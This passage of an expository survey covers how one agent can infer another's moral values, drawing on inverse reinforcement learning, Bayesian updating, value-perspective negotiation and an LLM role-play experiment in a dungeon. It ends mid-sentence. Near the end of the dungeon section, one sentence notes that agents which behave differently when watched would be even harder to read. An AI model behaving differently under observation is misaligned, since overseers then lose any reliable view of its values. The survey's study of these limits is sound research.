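Some newer simulations leave the whole judgment to a language model. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), each agent receives a summary of everything another agent did in the last turn, along with its own perceptions of those acts, moral leaning, existing relationships and levels of trust. It then writes an overall moral evaluation of one or two sentences and labels its attitude as approving, condemning or corrective. The instructions don't supply the other agent's beliefs or values, so this is close to blind judgment. They do include existing trust as an input, whereas Boissier and colleagues derive trust from judgments. An agent that already distrusts another may therefore judge the same conduct more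 severely and see its distrust confirmed.

Agents will probably need summaries of each other's character. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) argues that no agent with limited resources can work out the full consequences of every decision, so it has to rely on shortcuts, including judgments of character that it can carry over into new situations. It also stresses that an agent of good character can cause harm by accident. A judge can reduce the risk of mistaking an accident for bad character by treating an apparent violation as a reason to find out more. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes two agents who each follow a norm on certain conditions and lose contact for a time. When they meet again, one of them breaks the norm. Instead of punishing the violation at once, the other could take the violator's perspective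 and ask whether its preferences have changed.

### Taking another agent's value perspective

A judge can also evaluate proposed norms from another agent's point of view. Montes (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, built agents that estimate how well a proposed set of norms serves a value, first from their own point of view and then from what they think is another agent's. The main intended use is negotiation, where an agent does better if it can tell which proposals the other side might accept.

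Montes calls the result the alignment of the norms N with the value v, from perspective P:

alignment(N, v, P) = Σ 𝒫(z) · f(z)

The sum runs over all the outcomes z that could follow if the norms were in force. 𝒫(z) is the probability of z, which the agent predicts using game theory. The function f scores how well z serves the value as P understands it, from −1 for strong opposition to +1 for full support. When Alice takes Bob's perspective, she may apply f to different data, because she thinks Bob has different information, or use a different function, because she thinks Bob means something else by the value.

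In Montes's example, two fishers, Alice and Bob, compete for fishing spots, some more productive than others. Under the default rules, they may fight over a spot. Under "first in time", whoever reaches a spot first may fish there. Under "first to announce", Alice declares a spot in advance and has the right to it if she goes there. In each cell below, the first number is the alignment from Alice's perspective and the second is her estimate of the alignment from Bob's.

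| Value | Default | First in time | First to announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 / −0.51 | 0.76 / −0.15 | 0.84 / 0.00 |
| Achievement | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.19 | 1.00 / −0.87 |
| Power | 0.13 / −0.13 | −0.24 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Benevolence | −0.02 / −0.02 | −1.00 / −1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Conformity | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Sum | 1.09 / −0.57 | 0.09 / −0.73 | 3.84 / 0.13 |

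The largest gap is in achievement. Alice measures her own achievement by what she gains, but she thinks Bob measures his by how his gains compare with hers. When she has first choice of spot, she scores a perfect 1.00 and expects Bob to score −0.87.

Some of the other gaps come partly from how each function is built. Alice measures equality with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and she thinks Bob uses the ratio of the lower income to the higher. If one fisher earns 3 and the other earns 1, Alice's formula gives 0.5 and Bob's gives about −0.33. With two fishers and no losses, Alice's score can't fall below zero, while Bob's can go down to −1. Bob's score can therefore be negative where Alice's is positive even when they agree about which rules are more equal, and here both sets of scores put the three rules in the same order.

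Alice concludes that "first to announce" is the best proposal for both of them because it has the highest total from either perspective. This depends on her weighting all five values equally, which Montes presents only as an example. If Bob cares twice as much about achievement as about each of the other values, his totals become −0.48 for the default rules, −0.54 for "first in time" and −0.74 for "first to announce", so Alice would be offering him the option he likes least, thinking it was his favourite.

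Alice's change of perspective is also incomplete. She adopts her estimates of Bob's beliefs and of what he means by each value, but keeps her own assumptions about how the players in the game will behave and what each outcome is worth to them. Cointe and colleagues would call her partially informed. Montes notes that her conclusion can only be as accurate as her estimates of Bob.

### Where the information would come from

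Montes wrote Alice's estimates of Bob's beliefs and values into Alice's program as rules, so Alice didn't learn them. The experimenters replaced Robin Hood's beliefs with Little John's, so Robin Hood didn't find out what Little John believed either. Cointe and colleagues mention communication, inference and common knowledge as possible sources of such information, but say that how agents come to share it is "beyond the scope" of their paper. Their model can therefore show what a judge should conclude from given information about another agent, but not how the judge could get that information or how far to rely on it.

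They also assume that all agents share one vocabulary of values and moral labels. Agents may disagree about which acts support generosity, but they all choose from the same list of values. If that list doesn't include loyalty, A can't represent loyalty as B's reason for giving C the last dose of medicine, even if B says it was. The external observer's list of possible states similarly limited what A could know about B. Montes allows Alice and Bob to mean different things by "equality", but Alice still needs a definition of Bob's meaning that she can compute.

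Boissier and colleagues say that an agent can learn another's ethics either from what the other communicates or by observing its behaviour and reasoning from it. They argue that observation has to be the basis, because an agent can't count on others to communicate. For example, Little John could measure what share of Friar Tuck's actions comply with a rule, and assume that the friar holds the rule if the share is high. But if the friar never steals from anyone, he complies perfectly with Little John's ban on stealing from the poor, and Little John can't tell from this measure that the friar's own ban also covers the rich.

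## How much of an agent's morality can be read off its behaviour?

Little John could try to learn how far Friar Tuck's ban on stealing extends by watching him in many different situations. Machine learning researchers have studied a general version of this problem since the late 1990s, asking what an observer could work out about an agent's goals from unlimited data on its behaviour. The answer depends heavily on what the observer assumes about the agent.

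### From actions back to goals

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function scores states or actions, and the program develops a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and tries to recover the reward function. For a moral modeller, the reward function represents the values of the other agent, B. It might give three points for treating the sicker customer and one point for favouring a partner, with a large penalty for anything B's norms forbid.

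Agents usually care about later rewards too, but less than about immediate ones. If an agent collects R0, R1, R2 and so on at successive steps, the total it tries to maximise is

G = R0 + γR1 + γ²R2 + ...

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the policy is optimal, meaning that it maximises expected total reward. They found that a large set of reward functions can fit, a problem they called "degeneracy". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives an extreme case, the reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for it, so it fits any behaviour.

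Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change what B prefers. A change called potential shaping is harder to dismiss. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and alters the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the reward function R′ is the same as R, except that agent B also gets a bonus on reaching a state and loses it on leaving. Over time these gains and losses cancel out, apart from a fixed amount that depends only on where B started, so an agent that pursues R′ behaves exactly like one that pursues R. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, for agents that choose partly at random, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a change of this kind, "regardless of how rich the data is".

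Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out many reward functions, but B may not have such clear preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a later criticism that margin methods treat the demonstrated behaviour as clearly better than every alternative. If B hesitated for an hour between C and D before serving C, A would still infer that B firmly preferred serving C.

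How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes using these methods to copy an agent's behaviour from using them to understand its values. An engineer who wants a program to copy an expert can use any reward function that produces the right behaviour, and engineers have successfully guided self-driving vehicles this way. A wants to understand B's values, so A needs B's own reward function.

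Agents with different values can behave identically until circumstances change. Suppose B cares about results and gets two points for each customer the medicine cures. Another storekeeper, G, cares about doing its duty and gets one point for each dose it hands to a sick customer, whether or not the customer recovers. Both value keeping a dose in stock at 0.6 points. If the medicine cures half the people who take it, each storekeeper expects one point from handing over a dose, so both do it, and A could watch them for years without finding a difference. But if a weak batch cures only one person in five, B expects 0.4 points and keeps the dose, while G still hands it over.

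Skalse and Abate prove that no standard method can guarantee a reward function with the right best policies once the effects of actions, or the discount factor, have changed. A could still learn something from the weak batch itself. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Their result requires that the agent's rewards stay the same throughout and that the agent choose by a known rule, which mixes pursuing reward with some randomness.

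### Values or mistakes?

Suppose B serves D, who is healthy, before C, who is sick. B may care little about health, or it may care a great deal and have misread C's symptoms. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an observer can't distinguish an agent's values from its mistakes by behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. A pair explains the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows π completely and so can predict what the agent would do in every situation. Even then, the agent could have any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that produces π from it. Three of the possible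 pairs are especially simple.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about B |
|---|---|---|
| Does what B does, whatever the rewards | Zero for everything | B wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever B does, 0 for anything else | B wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever B does, 0 for anything else | B hates everything it does and always picks the worst option |

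Nobody would accept these as descriptions of a storekeeper, but A needs a reason to reject them. Scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps.

1. Anyone who has a pair that explains π can get π by running the planner on the reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than π.
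2. Anyone who has π can build each of the three pairs in the table with a little extra code. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation of π can be.
3. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward function also takes little code. If "B values health and usually promotes it" explains π, then "B values sickness and usually fails to promote it" is about equally simple.
4. The explanation that people would accept is probably more complex than π, because it has to specify which of B's actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

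The example for the last step is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence people's decisions. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planning would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views of what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and people sometimes change theirs when someone argues with them. A complete list of someone's choices would not include this information.

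The first three steps are rigorous, provided that the programming language can express the basic operations briefly. One could invent a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character, but only by already knowing that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fourth step as a conjecture. Part of their conclusion holds without it. If the sensible explanation were only as simple as the odd ones, Occam's razor would rank them roughly equally, and A would need some other reason to choose. If the conjecture is right, Occam's razor would lead A to the wrong explanation.

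They also consider other measures of simplicity. Taking a program's running time into account doesn't exclude the odd pairs. Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple doesn't help either, since each pair in the table has at least one very simple part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex wouldn't solve the problem, because someone could combine two of the odd pairs to meet that requirement.

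Watching B in more environments resolved the earlier ambiguity about results and duty, but it can't resolve this one, since the observer already knows what B would do in every one. This ambiguity could also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a helper does for B, B could have a reward function that makes the helper's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

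Yet people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and say nobody could learn them from observation alone.

Their poker example shows how such assumptions work. Alice has a strong hand and has to decide whether to fold or call Bob's bet. Bob can beat her only with two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the two cards. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's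 behaviour, as long as the reader could tell what the variables stood for. If she were human, one would look at how she plays when she knows what Bob holds, but inferring her goal from that assumes that she knows how to get what she wants in this easier case.

### Supplying the missing assumptions

Researchers have tried several ways to give the observer a better model of agents' mistakes. Some model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer them together with the agent's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites studies in which modelling people's uncertainty or their particular shortcomings improved the inference. It points out that these studies all assume a fixed policy, whereas a person's policy changes while they are learning a task.

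*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's argument and proposes using extra data. The observer collects behaviour on tasks where it knows the rewards or can have someone label them. It learns how behaviour corresponds to rewards on those tasks, then uses this to infer the rewards on tasks where it doesn't know them. For example, if A had seen B play a hundred games for known prizes, A could learn how often and in what way B blunders.

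This approach is reasonable, but it assumes that B makes the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks. Someone who plays carefully for money may be careless about a stranger's health. Labels are also harder to get for morality than for games, because an experimenter can set the prizes in a game but would have to know B's values already to label B's moral choices.

Morality raises a further problem because people disagree about which influences on behaviour are mistakes. Suppose B often serves familiar customers before sicker strangers. A might call this a bias that distorts B's concern for health, while E might call it loyalty and count it among B's values. A and E could still make identical predictions about B's behaviour. Asking B might help, but if B had never thought about the matter, its answer might depend on how A asked. So A may be relying on its own moral views when it decides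 what counts as one of B's errors.

### How wrong can the assumptions be?

Assumptions about an agent are never exactly right, so A wants to know how much small errors matter. Skalse and Abate studied the three assumptions researchers use most often.

- **Optimality:** the agent always takes an action with the highest expected total reward.
- **Noisy rationality**, also called Boltzmann rationality: the agent takes better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally. The number β measures how consistent the agent is.
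- **Maximum causal entropy:** the agent seeks reward but also gains something from keeping its behaviour random.

Suppose serving C is worth one point more to B than serving D. Under noisy rationality, B serves C 73% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 3. Under optimality, B always serves C, so serving D even once would disprove the assumption.

In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate ask which errors an observer can make and still learn a suitable reward function. An observer who assumes B is optimal can't make any. An observer who assumes noisy rationality has much more room for error, and will still learn which policies are best for B if B takes every action at least occasionally and takes its best actions most often. To get B's whole ranking of policies right, though, this observer can be wrong only about β. Assuming maximum causal entropy leaves more room for error than assuming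 optimality, but less than assuming noisy rationality.

A can still learn B's values if B occasionally slips, but not if a habit regularly leads B away from what it wants. If B cares most about health but usually serves whoever stands nearest the counter, A will conclude that B values nearness.

None of the three assumptions tolerates an error about the discount factor or the effects of actions. The 2022 paper required the learned reward function to match exactly, and Skalse and Abate expected a small error to do little harm. They tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. They could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they consider very large, however small the error about either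 the discount factor or the effects of actions.

A made-up example shows how a small error about an agent's discount factor can matter. Suppose B gains 99 points now by promising a customer the next delivery, and loses 100 points at the following step. If B's discount factor is 0.98, the promise is worth 99 − 98 = 1 point, so B makes it. If the factor were 0.999, the promise would be worth 99 − 99.9 = −0.9 points, and B would refuse. An observer who assumes 0.999 and sees B make the promise will conclude that B enjoys promising more, or minds the burden less, than it does.

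Small errors about B's behaviour itself can be even more misleading. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any assumption under which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, two policies can be almost identical while the reward functions behind them are almost opposite. This can happen when an agent's preferences are very weak. If β is 1 and B prefers C to D by only 0.02 points, B will serve C 50.5% of the time. If B prefers D by the same amount, it will serve C 49.5% of the time. Even after a thousand visits, A's estimate of this percentage would typically be off by about one point, so A could easily get B's preference backwards.

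These results concern the worst case. If B barely prefers C to D, a mistake about that preference does B little harm. The example of the promise depends on two large amounts that almost cancel out, and many moral choices aren't like that. Skalse and Abate note that an observer may avoid some of the problem cases by considering only certain kinds of reward function, if it can be sure that the agent's reward function is one of them. Still, their results show that an approximately correct account of how B makes decisions can't by itself guarantee an approximately correct account of B's values.

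According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the method still produces a well-defined reward function when its assumptions about behaviour are false, but the agent may be pursuing something else. A could therefore get a wrong answer that is clear and fits B's conduct, and have no reason to doubt it. Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, except perhaps in narrow settings. They recommend checking learned reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of information.

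### Known values, unknown beliefs

Even if A knew exactly what B valued, it might be unable to predict B's choices in a new situation, because those choices also depend on B's beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how well an observer can predict such choices from an agent's behaviour. They assume that an AI system acts as if it had an internal model of what causes what. The observer sees what happens after each decision but can't see the model.

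Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its utility is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. A patient's blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also matters. Patients fall into five equally common hidden types. The AI has learned exactly how well the treatments work in this population. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1.

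The table gives the utility of treatment 0 followed by that of treatment 1.

| Hidden type | Usual blood pressure | Utility as observed | With blood pressure fixed at 1, internal model 1 | With blood pressure fixed at 1, internal model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
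| Average | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both internal models fit the observed data perfectly. In the original population, an AI with either model would prefer treatment 1. Once blood pressure is fixed at 1, an AI with model 1 still prefers treatment 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, but an AI with model 2 prefers treatment 0, by 0.8 to 0.4. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. Nobody has seen the other three types with that blood pressure, so the data don't show what the AI expects to happen to them.

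Bellot and colleagues also show when an observer can be sure that the AI won't make a certain decision. The observer can rule out decision d* if some other decision, d, has a higher expected utility in every internal model that fits the data. When the AI has no further information about the patient, and the new situation fixes a variable Z at the value z, the condition is

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) > P_d*(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d*(Z ≠ z)

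where Y = 1 means that the treatment works, and P_d and P_d* are the probabilities observed under each decision. The condition makes the worst assumption about d and the best about d*. It supposes that d will fail for everyone the observer hasn't seen with Z = z, and that d* will work for all of them.

In the example, treatment 1 worked for 40% of all patients while their blood pressure was 1, and treatment 0 worked for 20%. The remaining 60% of patients had a blood pressure of 0. To rule out treatment 0, 0.4 would have to exceed 0.2 + 0.6, but it falls short by 0.4. To rule out treatment 1, 0.2 would have to exceed 0.4 + 0.6, but it falls short by 0.8. So the observer can't rule out either treatment.

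The observer could learn more if the new situation were more familiar. If 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and the patients with that blood pressure whom treatment 1 helped made up 81% of all patients, compared with 27% for treatment 0, the observer could rule out treatment 0. Even if treatment 0 helped the remaining 10% of patients, 0.81 would exceed 0.27 + 0.1. Bellot and colleagues also show that seeing the AI in several environments can narrow the possibilities.

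Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI is competent and optimal, and that the observer knows its utility. A competent AI has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has seen it, and an optimal one chooses whatever it expects to give the highest utility. Bellot and colleagues also calculated what happens when they relax some of these assumptions. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's guaranteed advantage is above zero.

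| What the observer can assume | Guaranteed advantage of treatment 1 | Guaranteed advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, known utility | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs may be off by up to 0.1, known utility | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI uses its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI uses its own measure of health, with no known link to the observed one | −1.00 | −1.00 |

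The last row is closest to A's position when A doesn't know the other agent's values. An advantage of −1 is the lowest possible, so the AI's past behaviour doesn't help the observer predict its choice. Knowing that the new situation will be different, but not how, doesn't help either.

Bellot and colleagues also consider whether an observer can tell if an AI believes its own decisions are fair. They call a decision fair if the AI expects the same utility as it would if the person had belonged to another group, such as another gender, and everything affected by that difference had changed too. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing a decision is fair, and also with it believing the decision is very unfair. So A could not learn whether B thought it had treated D fairly just by watching B at work, even if B were perfectly competent. Behaviour does put some limits on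 what the AI could believe about harm.

### Thirty-six characters in a dungeon

These theorems show what behaviour can't guarantee, but a modeller may still guess an agent's values well in practice. Measuring how well requires agents whose values are known in advance. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule created such agents by having the language model Llama 3.1-8B play characters in a text-based dungeon.

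Each character had one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine a moral stance (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic). Each also had one of four motivations: to gain wealth, stay safe, explore, or finish quickly. This gave 36 profiles. The characters moved through a grid of 100 rooms, where they met people in moral dilemmas and found objects they could take or leave. Before each action, the characters asked a question about their surroundings.

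Starace and Soule kept only games in which the character scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for acting in line with its profile. Further filtering left 10,338 games, with about 1.2 million steps in total. They trained neural networks to recognise the characters' profiles, using 70% of the games for training and 15% for the final test.

| | Motivation | Belief system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 4 | 9 |
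| Accuracy from guessing at random | 25% | 11% |
| Accuracy of the networks | 98–100% | 34.0% |
| Share of the information recovered | 97% | 16.3% |

The last row shows how much the networks' answers reduced uncertainty about the true label. Identifying one of nine equally common belief systems takes 3.17 bits of information, and the networks recovered 0.52 bits. The result for belief systems came from a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. An older type reached at most 24% accuracy. Raising the share of rooms with moral dilemmas from 30% to 81% improved its accuracy only from 19.2% to 23.0%.

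Accuracy varied a good deal between belief systems.

| | Good | Neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 35.9% | 23.2% | 41.6% |
| Neutral | 25.6% | 33.9% | 28.0% |
| Chaotic | 30.0% | 28.1% | 59.4% |

The network was best at recognising evil characters, with an average accuracy of 43.0%, compared with 30.5% for good characters and 28.4% for morally neutral ones. It often chose "true neutral", the middle of the grid, for characters it couldn't classify. True neutral characters made up 11% of the test games, but the network guessed true neutral 16% of the time, and only 23% of those guesses were right. Many of the wrong guesses were for chaotic neutral and lawful neutral characters, but the network also labelled 18% of neutral good and 17% of chaotic good characters as true neutral.

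Starace and Soule explain this by arguing that more motives fit helping than betrayal. A character may help a stranger out of compassion, because the rules require it, or to keep things in balance, but fewer outlooks lead someone to betray a stranger. They connect this with a distinction in moral philosophy between duties not to do particular things, such as harming or deceiving, and duties to do good, which one can fulfil in many ways. If they are right, A will learn more about B's morals from seeing B cheat a customer than from seeing B help one.

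The design of the game may partly explain why motivations were easier to recognise than belief systems. Starace and Soule told each character what sort of objects to want, then offered objects chosen to appeal to particular motivations. The networks also read the characters' questions, and a character who asks what a scepter is worth is probably interested in wealth. The scoring rules sometimes gave similar belief systems identical scores for the same action, so even a character who played its part perfectly could be hard to distinguish from characters with similar beliefs. Starace and Soule say that inverse reinforcement learning theory predicts the gap. But a reward function can describe either motivations or moral outlooks, so the theory doesn't explain why motivations should be so much easier to recognise.

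It is also unclear how well the characters represent agents with those values. One language model played all of them, and companies train such models to avoid harmful behaviour. In one of Starace and Soule's examples, a warden offers a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners. The character reports the abuse to the authorities, explaining that the sobs it heard sounded urgent, and still scores 0.9 for staying in character. Starace and Soule say that such softening is widespread in their data and probably comes from the model's safety training.

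This matters because the networks may have recognised evil characters by the awkward way the model played them. Starace and Soule give three reasons to doubt this explanation. The networks identified evil characters' motivations as well as anyone else's, accuracy differed greatly among the three evil belief systems, and the filter should have removed characters who didn't follow their profiles. The warden example weakens the last reason, since an action that seems out of character got a high score. They accept that they haven't ruled it out and suggest repeating the experiment with models that have had less safety training.

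Another limitation is that real agents may not fit any of the nine belief systems. Starace and Soule acknowledge that the neutral categories may be hard to recognise because their definitions specify little about how to behave. They also can't tell whether the missing 83.7% of the information was absent from the characters' behaviour or whether a better network would have found it.

Finally, Starace and Soule tested the same networks, without retraining them, on games played by other language models.

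| Model playing the characters | Accuracy on belief system | Accuracy on motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used in training) | 34.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% |

The networks could still recognise characters who wanted wealth but missed most of those who wanted safety. With Llama 3.3-70B, they labelled 99% of the characters lawful good. A separate language model judged a small sample and rated this larger model among the best at staying in character, so it wasn't playing badly. But its questions averaged about 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model. Starace and Soule conclude that the networks failed because the new models used language differently. Networks trained on each model's own games might do better, but the researchers didn't test this.

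The near-perfect results for motivation therefore depended partly on knowing one model's conversational style. A modeller that had learned to read the values of one kind of agent could misread the same values in another kind. Agents that behave differently when they know someone is watching would be even harder to read.

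## Why does moral knowledge arrive in pieces and stay tentative?

Costa says that one agent can learn another's morality only piece by piece, and that the result is always tentative. He doesn't say how much each piece should change the modeller's beliefs, but the modeller can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The rule also shows why a modeller learns a lot from some observations and nothing from others.

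### What a single act can teach

Suppose A is considering two hypotheses about which rule B, the storekeeper, follows: "need" (serve the sickest first) and "partners" (serve partners first). A has no reason to favour either, so A gives each a prior probability (its probability before the next observation) of 0.5.

A then sees a sick stranger and a healthy partner compete for a dose. A expects a need-follower to serve the stranger with probability 0.9 and a partner-follower to do so with probability 0.2. Neither number is 0 or 1, because B may slip or may know something that A doesn't. If B serves the stranger, the posterior probability, which is the revised one, is

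P(need | act) = P(act | need) × P(need) ÷ [P(act | need) × P(need) + P(act | partners) × P(partners)]

= 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82

This posterior becomes the prior for the next observation. The table follows A through four of them.

| What A sees | Probability under "need" | Probability under "partners" | A's probability for "need" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B serves a sick stranger before a healthy partner | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
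| B does so again | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| B serves a healthy partner before a sick stranger | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B serves a sick partner before a healthy stranger | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Only the ratio between the two middle columns matters. Each time B serves the sick stranger, the odds in favour of "need" rise by a factor of 4.5 (0.9/0.2). The contrary act cuts them by a factor of eight, so it more than cancels one of the earlier acts. The order of the acts makes no difference as long as B's way of deciding stays the same.

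In the last row the ratio is one, so A learns nothing about which of the two rules B follows. B's gift of the last dose to C was such a case, because C was both sicker and a partner, and seeing a hundred more like it wouldn't help A. A learns only when need and partnership favor different recipients, and A usually has to wait for that to happen, which is one reason the knowledge comes in pieces.

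*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) calls such agreement between hypotheses "overlap". It advises designers to choose hypotheses that overlap little, since near-duplicates waste computing time. That advice is hard to follow for moral rules, because two rules may agree on almost every ordinary day and still differ in the one case A cares about.

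The knowledge stays tentative because no number of acts can raise A's probability to 1. A could reach 1 by assuming that a partner-follower would never serve the stranger first, but then a single slip by a partner-follower would reduce the probability of "partners" to zero, and no later evidence could raise it again.

### When the true rule is missing

Now suppose that B follows "first come, first served", a rule A has never thought of. A watches 20 contests between a sick stranger and a healthy partner. The stranger happens to arrive first in ten of them, so B serves the stranger ten times and the partner ten times. Each pair of opposite acts multiplies the odds in favour of "need" by 4.5/8, or about 0.56. After ten such pairs, A is 99.7% sure that B puts partners first.

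If the stranger had arrived first in 14 of the 20 contests, A would have been more than 99.9% sure that B puts the sickest first, so A's confident opinion of B's loyalties would depend on which customers arrived earlier.

In this example A settles on whichever false rule better predicts what B does. This isn't guaranteed when every hypothesis is false, though statisticians often expect it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data scattered around a flat line. Half the points lay exactly on the line, but every hypothesis assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The flat line was the best of the hypotheses, yet as the data grew, Bayes' rule gave most of the probability to increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly.

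They address this by making the modeller learn more slowly, raising the probability of each observation to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, B's first act would raise "need" to 0.68 instead of 0.82. This worked well on their data, but it can't add a rule that the modeller lacks. After the 20 evenly split contests, A would still be 95% sure that B puts partners first.

Posterior probabilities only rank the hypotheses on the list. Albrecht and colleagues write that "they are no measure of truth". A therefore needs a separate check on whether even the most probable hypothesis is any good. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) presents such a check for agents that interact over time. A program uses the hypothesis to simulate many histories of the other agent's actions, scores them in several ways, and measures how unusual the real history would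 be among them.

A simple version works for the medicine store. The chance that a partner-follower would serve ten or more of 20 strangers is about 0.3%, and the chance that a need-follower would serve ten or fewer is below 0.001%. So A should doubt both rules, even the one with a posterior of 99.7%.

Such a test can also miss errors. If strangers had arrived first in only four of the 20 contests, B would have served four strangers, exactly as A would expect of a partner-follower. To find the error, A would have to check the order of arrival or test B by turning up early one morning. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that relying on observation without probing, as their method does, can be a drawback. A also can't learn from a failed test what to believe instead.

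Once A has thought of the right rule, A can learn it quickly. Suppose A gives "first come, first served" a probability of 1% and expects someone who follows it to serve the first arrival nine times out of ten. Eight contests, with the stranger arriving first in four, would raise that probability to 92%. In experiments by Albrecht and colleagues, a program chose among ten possible types of opponent, always including the true one. It often identified the right type within three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20.

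### Costa's model only grows

In Costa's own update, by contrast, each judgment only adds entries to A's moral model. Suppose a rule lets A praise storekeepers who serve the sickest first and blame those who don't. After the first three acts in the table, A's model holds B, three deeds, two instances of praise and one of blame. The model has grown piece by piece. But if A had entered "sickest first" as B's norm on the first day, the norm would stay even after a hundred contrary acts, which would only add a hundred deeds and a hundred instances of blame.

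The procedure also has no step for withdrawing a mistake. If A later found out that the "sick" stranger had been faking, A's praise for B would remain on record alongside whatever A added next. Costa's definitions don't forbid A from deleting an entry, but they don't specify when A should. He states that moral models are tentative but doesn't build this into how they change.

Costa's list of deeds is still worth keeping, because a modeller that stores only its latest probabilities can't test a rule it thinks of later against past deeds. The list would need enough detail for such tests, though. A record that B served the stranger on Tuesday is useless for testing "first come, first served" unless it also includes who arrived first. The obvious fix is to keep Costa's facts, attach a probability to each candidate norm, and recalculate the probabilities whenever A corrects a fact or thinks of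 a new norm.

### Motives on a continuous scale

A short list of rules is easy to work with, but it is also easy to get wrong. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Gregory Stanley, Jun Zhang and Richard Lewis propose a Utility Bayesian Model, in which the observer considers a continuous range of motives. They tested it with dictator games, in which a chooser picks one of two options, each giving some points to the chooser and some to another player, who has no say.

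In its simplest form, the model assigns each option the utility

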